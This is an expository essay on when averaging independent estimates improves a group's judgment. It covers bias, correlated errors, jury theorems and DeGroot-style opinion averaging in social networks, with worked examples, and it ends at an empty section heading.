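# When averaging independent errors in a social network improves a group's estimate

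## Signals, errors and averages

When many people estimate the same quantity separately, the average of their estimates is often closer to the truth than most of the individual estimates. This common finding is called the "wisdom of crowds". The usual explanation is that some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel in the average. Forecasters rely on this idea when they pool predictions, and some political theorists use it to defend democracy. It is harder to apply to a social network, meaning a set of people and the links along which they pass opinions, because people who talk can copy one another's mistakes or deliberately mislead one another.

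In *When Networks Mislead*, which is about voters, Lee and Hsiao (2025) use "noise filtering" to mean the cancelling of errors among people who talk to each other. They contrast it with an opposing force, "partisan bluffing", in which supporters exaggerate their candidate's merits.

### The model and its three conditions

Suppose a committee has to judge a job applicant, and the applicant has some true quality, written θ. No member sees θ directly. Member i has a *signal*, which is private evidence from an interview or a work sample, and the signal equals the true quality plus an error:

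s_i = θ + e_i

If the applicant deserves 70 out of 100 and three members have signals of 62, 75 and 76, their errors are −8, +5 and +6. The average signal is 71, which is off by only one point, although each member was off by at least five.

An error can combine *noise*, which varies from person to person and averages zero, with *bias*, which pushes reports in one direction and does not average out. If the interview format makes confident speakers seem better than they are, every signal about a confident applicant might come out ten points higher, at 72, 85 and 86, for an average of 81. Averaging reduces the noise as much as before but leaves all ten points of bias.

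For the average to approach θ as more people join, it is enough that three conditions hold.

The first is honesty. A report is honest if it equals what the sender believes, with nothing selectively withheld. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) cites research in which Wall Street earnings forecasts are biased in predictable directions because of investment-banking relationships or the analysts' own career concerns. Averaging such forecasts gives the average of what analysts found it useful to say, which may differ from the average of what they believe.

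Errors are independent when knowing one person's error tells you nothing about another's. The reports themselves may well agree, since two good judges are both tracking θ. Judging alone does not guarantee independence. People often suppose it does, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls a tempting mistake. Voters who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses, share a language and methods, and sit in the same hot room. A secret ballot prevents copying but does not remove these shared influences. On the hiring committee, two members who have read the same overgenerous reference letter will tend to err upwards together.

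Errors are unbiased when the estimates centre on the truth. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, give anchoring as an example of bias. If one group hears the number 400 mentioned in passing before guessing how many candies a jar holds, and another group hears 800, the two groups' average guesses differ widely. At least one average must be wrong, and adding more guessers would not correct it.

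By the law of large numbers, if honest reports have independent errors centred on the truth, the average of enough of them will almost certainly be as close to the truth as anyone cares to specify. If individual reports are very noisy, the group needs more of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mathematicians can considerably weaken the assumptions that errors are independent and that all members are equally good judges, and still prove the result. They must still assume that the errors are centred on the truth (unbiasedness), which the entry calls "suspicious".

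When guesses centre on the wrong value, the average of a larger group tends to fall closer to that wrong value. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, asked 105 students in São Paulo to guess the number of candies in a jar that held 636. The average guess was 531, 16.5 per cent too low. They drew thousands of random subsets from the 105 guesses. The average of five guesses fell within 5 per cent of the truth about 14 per cent of the time. Groups of twenty or more came that close less often than a single student picked at random, and the chance shrank towards zero as the groups grew. When the students judged the length of a paper strip, a task on which they had almost no bias, larger groups were more likely to come close.

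### Galton's ox

The standard example of the wisdom of crowds comes from *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907), a short article about a weight-judging contest at a livestock show in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. Francis Galton discarded 13 defective or illegible entry cards, which left 787. The median guess was 1207 lb, 0.8 per cent above the actual weight of 1198 lb. Galton thought this result "more creditable to the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment" than one might have expected. The article did not give the mean. After a reader estimated it from the published table, Galton gave the correct figure as 1197 lb in a reply, *Ballot Box* (Galton, 1907).

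Galton's published numbers are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, found the organiser's letter among the working papers in London, and it gives the weight of the ox as 1197 lb. Galton had miscopied the weight in a draft and then changed the wrong number while trying to make the arithmetic consistent. The median of the 787 guesses, the 394th in rank, was 1208 lb, which was 11 lb too high, while the mean had no error.

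That result is striking given how scattered the guesses were. A quarter of the competitors guessed 1162 lb or less and a quarter guessed 1236 lb or more, so at least half of them missed by 35 lb or more. The contest also seems to have come fairly close to meeting the conditions. Competitors had paid to enter and could win a prize for accuracy, and Galton described their judgments as "uninfluenced by oratory and the like". But F. H. Perry-Coste, a reader of *Nature*, suspected that the great majority of competitors at such shows were butchers, farmers and other cattle men who competed often and compared notes afterwards, which would make the result a *vox expertorum*, a voice of experts. Comparing notes could also have taught them the same rules of thumb, leading them to make the same errors. Galton believed that many competitors were not experts but admitted he had no facts to test this.

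The average was exactly right partly by luck. Even if all 787 errors were independent and unbiased, an average of guesses this scattered would typically miss by about two pounds. More importantly, one contest yields only one group error, which is not enough to tell whether crowds at cattle shows are generally unbiased or this one happened to do well on this ox.

People may be more likely to remember contests in which the average was accurate. Galton's article about the ox might never have become famous if the average guess had been far off. The 139 students who judged the length of a paper strip for Nobre and Fontanari averaged 22.0 cm, 1.8 per cent below the true length of 22.4 cm. The same students then guessed the number of pages in a book, and their average was 561, 28.4 per cent below the true number of 784.

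The remedy is to examine every contest in a large set, including those where the crowd did badly. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) examines 15,455 contests from a long-running survey of professional economists, with about 35 forecasters in each. The mean forecast missed by about 20 per cent on average, compared with about 22 per cent for a forecaster picked at random. The mean beat most of the participants in 67 per cent of contests and all of them in 1.5 per cent. Averaging helped, but much less than the ox example suggests, and the paper attributes the crowd's reputation to selective attention to its successes.

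Reia and Fontanari had earlier investigated why the gain is so small. In 8,650 contests from the same survey, they replaced the economists with simulated forecasters whose guesses were just as scattered but independent and centred on the truth. The simulated crowds beat most of their members in 99.8 per cent of contests, against 66.8 per cent for the real ones. Reia and Fontanari attributed the difference to bias, and calculated that 85 per cent of the real crowd forecasts were unlikely to have come from unbiased forecasters.

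This reading seems too narrow. The simulated forecasters were independent as well as unbiased, so a failure of either condition could produce the gap. When nobody foresees a recession, every forecast for that quarter is too optimistic, and a test that examines one contest at a time cannot distinguish this shared error from a permanent bias. Distinguishing them requires many contests, because shared errors change direction from one contest to another while a bias does not. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari think it "not too far-fetched" to assume independence, because the economists do not see each other's predictions. But economists read the same official statistics and learn similar models, which is enough to correlate their errors.

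### Facts and preferences

Galton offered the ox contest as a lesson about democracy, supposing that the average competitor was about as fit to judge the ox's weight as the average voter is to judge most political issues. But the ox had a weight whatever anyone thought of it, so guesses could be too high or too low. Theorems about wise crowds require a correct answer that exists independently of the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is unclear whether the question in a presidential election is who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. A vote on the public good can be an estimate, and errors in estimates can cancel, but a vote based on preference may simply record what the voter wants. Officials can miscount such votes, but the preferences themselves contain no errors for other people's preferences to offset.

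Galton's case for the median was more about combining preferences than estimates. He was concerned with juries that set damages and committees that set grants. According to Pearson (1924), in *The Life, Labours and Letters of Francis Galton*, he objected to the average because it gives power to "cranks" in "proportion to their crankiness". If five committee members favour grants of £80, £90, £100, £110 and £1,000, the mean is £276, which four of the five think far too large. The median is £100, and no majority would vote to raise or lower it. That is a good reason to pay £100, but it does not show that the median is an accurate estimate.

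Many real questions mix common and individual values. Lee and Hsiao give each candidate some benefits that all voters value equally and others that help one party's supporters at the expense of the other's. Only the benefits valued by all can serve as a common θ. In *The wisdom of crowds in matters of taste*, Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2018) had people predict how much they would enjoy pieces of music and short films, so the correct answer differed from person to person. They found that other people's judgments could still improve these predictions, and that the gain depended partly on how closely the crowd's preferences resembled the person's own.

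### The group's accuracy and the member's

Discussion can make people more accurate in two senses. It can move the group's average closer to the truth, or it can move the typical member's estimate closer. One can happen without the other. Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and their signals are 88, 104 and 108. If they report separately, the group average is 100 and the typical member is off by 8.

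Now suppose they speak in turn, each giving the midpoint between their own signal and the average of what they have heard. The first says 88. The second says 96, halfway between 104 and 88. The third has heard an average of 92 and says 100. Listening has helped the typical member, who is now off by only 5.3, but the group average has fallen from 100 to 94.7. The first speaker's signal now makes up 62.5 per cent of that average, up from a third, and the first speaker happened to be furthest from the truth. A luckier order would have hurt the average less, but relying so heavily on one signal is risky when nobody knows in advance whose is best.

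Da and Huang found this pattern on Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast company earnings. Users who looked at other people's forecasts before making their own were individually more accurate, but the consensus of their forecasts was less accurate. Since users may choose to look when they know little, Da and Huang also ran an experiment with the site. For randomly chosen stocks and users, they hid the other forecasts, collected a blind forecast, then revealed the others and allowed a revision. Across the 13 stocks in the pilot, the blind consensus was more accurate than the revised one for ten, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. The site switched to blind forecasting in November 2015.

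A group's average can do well on either measure without beating most members. Mathematically, the squared error of the average can never exceed the members' average squared error, yet Reia and Fontanari found a contest in which about 85 per cent of the forecasters did better than the crowd. Four of the 39 participants had submitted wild forecasts.

### Kinds of evidence

The Network Dynamics Group's *Collective Intelligence*, a summary of research at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that communication can cause herding but that some network structures may improve the group's estimate. Several kinds of evidence help show when that happens. Mathematical results establish what follows if certain conditions hold, and how much a given amount of shared error reduces accuracy, but they cannot establish that a real committee meets those conditions. Models of incentives show when honesty benefits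 the sender, given assumptions about what the sender wants. In a simulation, a researcher can track a thousand voters through hundreds of rounds of talk and change one feature at a time, but the voters follow the researcher's rules. Controlled experiments use real people and can isolate the effect of seeing someone else's estimate, though often on artificial tasks without the stakes of an election. Researchers have also measured how strongly errors move together in practice in professional forecasters, opinion polls and AI models.

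## How much averaging helps, and what shared errors cost

Suppose the hiring committee must choose between two applicants whose true qualities are 77.9 and 46.4. Each member has one signal about each applicant, and the errors have a standard deviation (typical size), σ, of 40 points. That is more than the 31.5 points between the applicants, so a member acting alone will often prefer the weaker one. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a member with one signal on each applicant ranks them correctly about 71 per cent of the time. Averaging 25 independent signals on each raises this to more than 99 per cent.

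Now suppose the members' errors are slightly related. The *error correlation*, ρ, measures how strongly two people's errors move together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly in step). With ρ = 0.1, which two members comparing notes would hardly notice, 25 signals on each applicant give the right ranking about 93 per cent of the time. Adding more signals can't raise this above about 96 per cent.

### Independent errors

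The average of n honest reports is the true quality plus the average of the n errors:

s̄ = θ + (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n)/n

If the errors are unbiased, their average has an expected value of zero. Each error has variance σ², which is its expected squared distance from zero. The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of the errors has variance nσ². Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², which gives

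Var(s̄) = nσ²/n² = σ²/n

The typical error of the average is the square root of this, σ/√n. Averaging the estimates of 25 committee members reduces it from 40 points, for one member, to 8. Halving that to 4 points takes 100 members.

Chebyshev's inequality turns this into a proof of convergence. For any quantity with a finite variance, the probability of landing at least a distance ε from its expected value is at most the variance divided by ε². For the average report, this means

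P(|s̄ − θ| ≥ ε) ≤ σ²/(nε²)

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as n grows, however small ε is. The inequality holds for any distribution of errors, so it can greatly overstate the number of members needed. It requires 320 members to guarantee that the average falls within 10 points of the truth at least 95 per cent of the time, but 62 are enough if the errors are normal.

This proof needs the errors to have a finite variance and to be uncorrelated, but not necessarily independent, because the variances of uncorrelated errors add up. If the errors are independent and follow the same distribution, a stronger version of the law of large numbers needs only a finite mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this version to Andrey Kolmogorov.

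Some distributions produce extreme errors so often that they have no mean. One is the Cauchy distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has far fatter tails. The average of 1,000 independent Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single error, because a larger group is more likely to include someone whose error outweighs everyone else's combined. The median still converges on the truth, since an enormous overestimate moves it no further than a slight one. Scores out of 100 cannot have tails like these, but a few wild reports can distort the mean of a small group in a similar way.

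Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that the median converges to the truth if each person's error has a median of zero, and notes that this is plausible for symmetric errors but perhaps not for others. If nine reports in ten are 10 points too low and the tenth is 90 points too high, the errors have a mean of zero, so the average of many such reports approaches the truth, but their median stays 10 points below it.

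### Correlated errors

To see what correlation does, split each member's error into a bias b, a shared error c and a personal error u_i:

e_i = b + c + u_i

Unlike the bias, the shared error changes from one occasion to the next and averages zero over many of them. If c and u_i together have variance σ², and two members' errors have correlation ρ, then the shared error has variance ρσ² and the personal error has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging divides the variance of the personal errors by n and leaves b and c as they were. The expected squared error of the group average is therefore

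b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding up the variances and covariances directly gives the same formula and shows that it also holds when ρ is negative. The variance of the sum of n errors is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing this total by n² gives the variance of the average, σ²/n + (n − 1)ρσ²/n.

With σ = 40 and no bias, a correlation of 0.1 between members' errors leaves a shared error of about 12.6 points that averaging can't remove. The correlation has little effect in small groups. With two members, it raises the variance of the average from 800 to 880. With 25 members, it raises the variance from 64 to about 218, and the typical error from 8 points to nearly 15.

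The *effective number of sources* is the number of independent sources that would give an average as precise as the actual one. Calling it m and setting σ²/m equal to σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n] gives

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ. An unlimited number of members is therefore equivalent to ten independent ones when the correlation is 0.1, and to two when it is 0.5.

| Signals on each applicant | Correct ranking, independent errors | Correct ranking, ρ = 0.1 | Effective number of sources, ρ = 0.1 |
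|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% | 1 |
| 5 | 89% | 85% | 3.6 |
| 25 | 99.7% | 93% | 7.4 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 95% | 9.2 |
| No limit | 100% | 96% | 10 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out this kind of equivalence for a decision maker who consults several experts. Focusing on normal errors, they found that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low". They also found that when sources are positively dependent, the value to the decision maker of consulting one more can fall very quickly, and the total value can level off well below the value of knowing the truth. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same ceiling of 1/ρ for experts who report probabilities, using a different measure of accuracy.

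Weighting the reports unequally cannot beat the ceiling when all members are equally accurate and every pair's errors have the same correlation, because equal weights are already the best ones. In less symmetrical cases it sometimes can. For example, if one expert's error is always exactly twice another's, doubling the better expert's estimate and subtracting the other's gives the exact truth. This requires knowing the relationship between the errors almost perfectly. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, agree with Clemen and Winkler that an extra correlated expert usually adds very little, but show that the formula "gives bizarre results" as the errors approach such an exact relationship.

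In practice, people have to estimate the correlations from past forecasts, and the estimates are poor. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviews several comparisons in which weights based on estimated correlations did worse than weights that ignored them. So it is often sensible to ignore correlation when choosing the weights. Correlation still matters when deciding how far to trust the result, since a simple average of 25 correlated reports may be only as accurate as an average of seven independent ones.

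### How many people to ask, and whom

Clemen's review also covers research on how many forecasters to consult. Robin Hogarth recommended between 6 and 20, and more when the forecasters differ more. Libby and Blashfield found that most of the improvement came from combining the first two or three.

The error formula helps to reconcile these answers. Averaging n people's estimates instead of relying on one person's reduces the expected squared error by σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/n). The largest possible reduction is σ²(1 − ρ), so a group of n achieves 1 − 1/n of the possible gain, whatever the correlation. Two people achieve half of it and three achieve two-thirds, which fits Libby and Blashfield's finding. Six achieve 83 per cent and twenty achieve 95 per cent. A high correlation makes the possible gain smaller, so if each forecaster costs a fixed amount, it makes sense to stop adding them sooner.

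The best kind of member also depends on the size of the group. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* considers types of forecaster whose errors are more alike within a type than between types. In small groups the most accurate type should be in the majority, and in large groups the type whose members share the least error should dominate. For example, suppose one pool of interviewers has σ = 30 and ρ = 0.5, perhaps because they all trained together, and a second pool has σ = 40 and ρ = 0.1. A committee of three does slightly better with interviewers from the first pool. A committee of four or more does better with the second pool, even though its members are individually less accurate. In very large committees, the typical error is about 21 points with the first pool and 13 with the second.

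Sometimes the person combining the reports can remove a shared error. Suppose every member reads the same reference letter, holds a separate interview, and reports the midpoint of the two impressions. If letters and interviews are equally noisy, the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, so the average of their reports is never more accurate than the average of two equally noisy independent reports. Say the applicant deserves 70, the letter suggests 90 and the interviews average 70. The reports average 80. A chair who has also read the letter can double 80 and subtract 90 to recover the interview average of 70. The ceiling of 1/ρ applies to someone who has only the reports and does not know what the members have in common. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) examines the general problem of combining expert opinions that are dependent because of shared information.

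### Shared errors in a comparison

The 93 and 96 per cent figures for the two applicants rest on the assumption that the shared error about one applicant is unrelated to the shared error about the other, as it would be if each had a separate referee who might be generous or harsh.

A shared error that affects both applicants equally does not change the difference between their averages. For example, the committee might meet on a hot afternoon and mark everyone 15 points too low. With ρ = 0.1 and shared errors of this kind, averaging 25 signals on each applicant ranks them correctly 99.8 per cent of the time, and the figure approaches 100 per cent as the committee grows. The error still matters if the committee compares applicants with a fixed standard. If it marks everyone 15 points too high, the weaker applicant's average will tend towards 61.4 and pass a threshold of 60.

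Shared errors do the most harm to a ranking when they push the two assessments in opposite directions, as when voters read a newspaper that flatters one candidate and disparages the other. If r is the correlation between the shared errors about the two candidates, and the personal errors are unrelated, the difference between the two averages has variance

2σ²[ρ(1 − r) + (1 − ρ)/n]

With r = 0, this gives the 96 per cent ceiling. With r = −1, where any amount added to one candidate is subtracted from the other, the ceiling drops to about 89 per cent.

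Similarly, a bias that favours both applicants equally does not affect their ranking, but a 40-point bias towards the weaker applicant makes that applicant look better on average. Choosing by one signal on each then picks the better applicant 44 per cent of the time, and averaging 25 independent signals on each does so only 23 per cent of the time.

### Majority votes

Committees often vote instead of averaging scores. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the counterpart of the law of large numbers for a vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that voters are independent and that each is right with the same probability p. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. It approaches certainty because, by the law of large numbers,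 the proportion of correct votes approaches p, which is more than half. If p is below one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches zero.

If each committee member votes for the applicant with the higher signal, each is right 71 per cent of the time (p = 0.71). The majority is right about 80 per cent of the time in a committee of three and 98.7 per cent of the time in a committee of 25. Averaging the 25 members' scores does a little better, at 99.7 per cent, because a vote doesn't record how strongly each member preferred one applicant. In an electorate of 10,001 independent voters who are each right only 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

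These numbers depend heavily on independence. Correlation has less predictable effects on votes than on averages, because the pairwise correlations between errors determine the variance of an average but do not fully determine how often a majority is right. In one theorem, Kaniovski (2008) finds that positive correlation makes a jury less reliable and that enlarging such a jury can make it worse until it reaches a certain size. In another, he identifies a family of cases in which correlation makes no difference. By the error formula, enlarging a group never increases the expected error of its average if the members are equally accurate and equally correlated.

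Pivato summarises several papers by Krishna Ladha on correlated votes. In 1992 Ladha showed that the majority still approaches certainty if the average covariance between voters is small enough. In 1995 he examined voters who influence one another and found, as Sven Berg had, that this result fails in a simple model of contagion called a Pólya urn. The urn starts with two balls marked "right" and one marked "wrong". Each voter draws a ball, votes accordingly, and puts it back with another of the same kind, so every vote makes the next voter more likely to agree. Ladha and Berg found that the majority still does better than a single voter, but the gain is small. Any single voter is right two-thirds of the time, and the majority of a huge electorate is right three-quarters of the time, because a few early mistakes can leave "wrong" balls permanently in the majority.

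Voters can share errors without influencing one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, start from the objection that voters have causes in common, such as the same evidence. Once we hold all those causes fixed, the votes are plausibly independent. But we can then no longer plausibly assume that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, because the shared evidence is sometimes misleading. They replace Condorcet's assumption with a weaker one, that evidence tends to help voters more often than it misleads them to the same degree. They conclude that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

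For example, suppose the evidence is sound in 80 per cent of trials, and each juror in those trials has a 70 per cent chance of being right. In the other 20 per cent, a convincing witness is lying, and each juror has a 30 per cent chance. A single juror is right in 62 per cent of all trials and a majority of 25 jurors in 79 per cent, but no jury, however large, is right in more than 80 per cent. In the trials with the lying witness, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. If jurors were independent and each right 62 per cent of the time, Condorcet's theorem implies that a large enough jury would almost certainly be right.

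Pivato's own theorem seems to point the other way. It covers averages as well as many kinds of vote, and for averages the reasoning is short. The variance of an average is

(average variance)/n + (1 − 1/n) × (average covariance between two people)

If the average covariance shrinks to zero as the group grows, and the average variance grows more slowly than the group, both terms go to zero and the average of unbiased estimates converges on the truth, even if many of the errors are correlated. Pivato shows that this can happen in a social network where only neighbours have correlated errors, provided the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than the population. The average can also converge on the truth after people discuss their estimates, if nobody becomes too influential.

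A weak correlation among everyone's errors can reduce the precision of an average far more than a strong correlation within small groups. Suppose a million voters live in 10,000 villages of 100, with an error correlation of 0.5 within each village and none between villages. Each village is then equivalent to just under two independent voters, and the whole country to about 19,800. That is a large loss, but the average is still very precise. If instead every pair of voters in the country has an error correlation of 0.001, perhaps because they all watch the same broadcaster, the million voters are equivalent to only about 1,000 independent ones.

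Both theorems are correct, and which one describes a real electorate depends on how far its shared errors spread. Pivato's condition fails if one misleading report reaches a fixed share of voters however large the electorate becomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conclusion that huge groups are infallible is so implausible that it counts against the premises of any theorem that implies it. This objection seems right for national elections, where voters rely on a limited body of public evidence. It is less clearly right when each new person can collect fresh evidence, as when chemists run separate tests on the same liquid, although a property of the liquid could still spoil every test.

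### Errors that offset one another

Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgments has an expected squared error no larger than that of one member picked at random, where the random choice may favour more skilled members. By this standard even a strongly correlated crowd can be wise, which gives reason to doubt the common claim that a wise crowd requires independence. With equally accurate members and equal weights, averaging reduces the expected squared error by σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/n), which is positive for any correlation ρ below 1. A bias shared by all members does not change the size of this reduction.

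Davis-Stober and colleagues applied their test to an experiment on sports betting in which the information given to participants increased their biases. The crowd was not especially accurate, but it beat individuals in every condition. Being wise in this sense is therefore a fairly weak requirement, and a crowd that meets it can still be too inaccurate to rely on.

Their more surprising result is that averaging helps most when errors are as negatively correlated as possible, so that when one member guesses too high, another tends to guess too low. In the committee of 25, a correlation of −0.02 between every pair would reduce the typical error from the 8 points expected with independent errors to 5.8, the same as averaging 48 independent members. Pivato agrees that there is "no such thing as 'too much' anticorrelation" between voters.

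The errors in a large group cannot all be strongly negatively correlated, because three people cannot all be on opposite sides of the truth from one another. If every pair has the same correlation, it cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −1 for two people but only about −0.04 for 25. Correlations between some members can be more negative if the group splits into opposing camps, and Pivato mentions parliamentary debate and adversarial trials as possible sources of offsetting errors. If half the voters overrate a candidate by 20 points and half underrate the candidate by 20, their errors cancel, but a 60 to 40 split leaves an error of 4 points. Pivato warns that the correlation within camps may reduce accuracy more than the opposition between them improves it. Offsetting errors also seem to be uncommon, because the shared evidence and habits of thought that the Stanford Encyclopedia of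 Philosophy describes usually make people wrong in the same direction.

Still, this result is useful when choosing whom to add to a small group. Suppose one judge has a typical error of 40 points. Averaging with a second judge who is just as accurate, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first judge's, lowers the typical error to 38. Averaging instead with a judge whose typical error is 60 points, but whose errors are uncorrelated with the first judge's, lowers it to 36, so the less accurate judge is the better addition.

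Diversity improves a group's average when members make different errors without making larger ones. The diversity prediction theorem, an exact identity, says that a crowd's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the diversity of their estimates, meaning the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean. Nobre and Fontanari point out that greater diversity does not necessarily reduce the crowd's error, because a change that increases diversity may also change the members' average error. If 25 independent members become noisier, with σ rising from 40 to 60, the expected diversity of their estimates rises from 1,536 to 3,456, but the expected squared error of their average also rises, from 64 to 144. Reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.1 to 0 while σ stays at 40 raises expected diversity only from 1,382 to 1,536, but cuts the expected squared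 error of the average from 218 to 64.

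## How honest reports combine when they travel through a network

Errors can also become correlated after people receive their signals, because people share their estimates. To isolate that effect, suppose every member of a group has an independent, unbiased signal with the same typical error σ and always reports honestly. If one person collected all the signals, they could average them. In a social network, each person instead hears from a few others, revises their own estimate, and passes on the result, which already mixes several people's signals.

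### Repeated averaging

The standard description of this process is the DeGroot model, named after Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Everyone starts with their own signal as their estimate. In each round, they replace it with a weighted average of the estimates they listen to, usually including their own. If T_ij is the share of attention that person i gives to person j, and each person's shares add up to 1, the rule is

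x_i(t + 1) = T_i1 x_1(t) + T_i2 x_2(t) + … + T_in x_n(t)

The shares stay the same from round to round.

The three committee members from the earlier example, with signals of 62, 75 and 76, sit in a row. The middle member talks to both of the others, who don't talk to each other. Everyone gives equal weight to themselves and to each person they hear.

| Round | First member | Middle member | Third member |
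|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 75 | 76 |
| 1 | 68.5 | 71 | 75.5 |
| 2 | 69.8 | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| 3 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 72.5 |
| Eventually | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |

They end up agreeing on 71.6 instead of the plain average, 71.

Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain when this kind of talk leads to agreement. There must be a chain of attention from every person to every other. Someone with the lowest estimate then listens to someone with a higher one, and someone with the highest listens to someone with a lower one, so the gap tends to close. But estimates can also cycle forever, as when two people each adopt the other's estimate outright. In a connected network, one person who gives some weight to their own current estimate is enough to prevent this.

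### Influence weights

The estimate everyone agrees on is a weighted average of the original signals. A person's *influence weight*, s_i, is the share of that estimate that comes from their signal.

To find the weights, notice that if the group started afresh from its round-one estimates, it would reach the same final estimate, since the talk would simply continue. Applying the weights to the original signals must therefore give the same answer as applying them to the round-one estimates, whatever the signals were. That requires

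s_j = s_1 T_1j + s_2 T_2j + … + s_n T_nj

for every person j, with all the weights adding up to 1. So a person has as much influence as their listeners pass on to them, and attention from an influential listener counts for more. Google's PageRank system for ranking web pages rests on a similar calculation.

When attention is mutual and everyone divides theirs equally, each person's weight is the number of people they listen to (including themselves, if they do) divided by the group's total of these numbers. In the row of three, the numbers are 2, 3 and 2, so the weights are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7.

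Since a signal with weight s_i contributes s_i²σ² to the variance of the final estimate, that variance is

σ²(s_1² + s_2² + … + s_n²)

and the effective number of sources is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the row of three this is 49/17, or about 2.9.

No network can raise it above 3. For any n weights that add up to 1, the sum of their squares equals 1/n plus the sum of the squared differences between each weight and 1/n. The sum of squares is smallest when all the weights are equal, so with equally precise independent signals, no pattern of communication produces a more accurate estimate than the plain average. Communication can match the plain average, but only if everyone receives as much attention in total as they give. This happens in a ring where each person listens equally to themselves and their two neighbours.

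Talking helps the individual members far more. If σ is 40 points, a member of the row of three starts with a typical error of 40 points and ends with one of 23.6, an improvement of more than 16. The group loses half a point of accuracy, since the plain average of the three signals has a typical error of 23.1.

### A star network

The loss is larger when one person is a *hub*, with far more connections than most others. Suppose ten people form a star, in which the hub talks to all nine others and they talk only to the hub. Each person includes their own estimate in the average, so the hub averages ten estimates and each of the others averages two, for a total of 10 + 9 × 2 = 28. The hub's influence weight is 10/28, or 36 per cent, and everyone else's is 2/28, or 7 per cent. The squared weights add up to 136/784, so the ten signals are worth about 5.8 independent ones.

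With n people, the hub's weight is n/(3n − 2), which is always more than a third. The effective number of sources is (3n − 2)²/(n² + 4n − 4), which never reaches 9.

| People in the star | Hub's influence weight | Effective number of sources | Typical error after talk (σ = 40) | Typical error of the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 2.9 | 23.6 | 23.1 |
| 10 | 36% | 5.8 | 16.7 | 12.6 |
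| 100 | 34% | 8.5 | 13.7 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 33% | 8.95 | 13.4 | 1.3 |
| No limit | 33% | 9 | 13.3 | 0 |

The final estimate is still unbiased, because the hub's signal is as likely to be too high as too low. But a third of the hub's error ends up in everybody's opinion, where it has the same effect as an error everyone shared from the start. When a thousand people reach agreement through a hub, their consensus is slightly less reliable than the average of nine independent estimates.

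The group nearly avoids this. After the first round, the hub holds the plain average of all ten signals, which is the best possible estimate. In the second round, the hub averages that estimate with nine others, each made up half of the hub's own original signal. This raises the signal's share of the hub's estimate from 10 per cent to 46 per cent, before it settles at 36 per cent.

### Double counting

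The hub's mistake in the second round is *double counting*, or treating one piece of evidence heard by several routes as several pieces. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias" in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*. In their model, it makes a person's influence depend on both how accurate and how well connected they are.

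Averaging is correct in the first round. If errors are independent and normally distributed, a Bayesian (someone who updates their beliefs by the rules of probability) with no strong prior opinion would also average the signals, giving more weight to more precise ones. Continuing to average in the same way becomes a mistake once the estimates are mixtures of one another.

If the members of the star were careful Bayesians who knew its shape, the nine others would instead recognise the hub's new estimate as the average of all ten signals and adopt it in the second round. The hub would keep its estimate, realising that the others had nothing new to report. Everyone would hold the plain average after two rounds. In the row of three, the two outer members would likewise adopt the middle member's 71, and the discussion would then end.

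This is much harder in a larger network. When a friend reports an estimate, the listener has to work out which signals it contains and which of them they have already counted. This depends on whom the friend listens to and what those people had heard by then. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2010), in *Opinion Dynamics and Learning in Social Networks*, note that Bayesian models require people to have a reliable model of the world and to form complex conjectures about how others behave. They still consider Bayesian models a useful benchmark, partly because there was too little evidence to choose among the many possible rules of thumb.

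An easier remedy is to pass on the original signals with names attached. Someone who hears "Maria's interview suggested 62" from three colleagues can tell that they are all describing the same interview, which wouldn't be clear if each colleague had only leaned towards a low score.

### When talk improves the average

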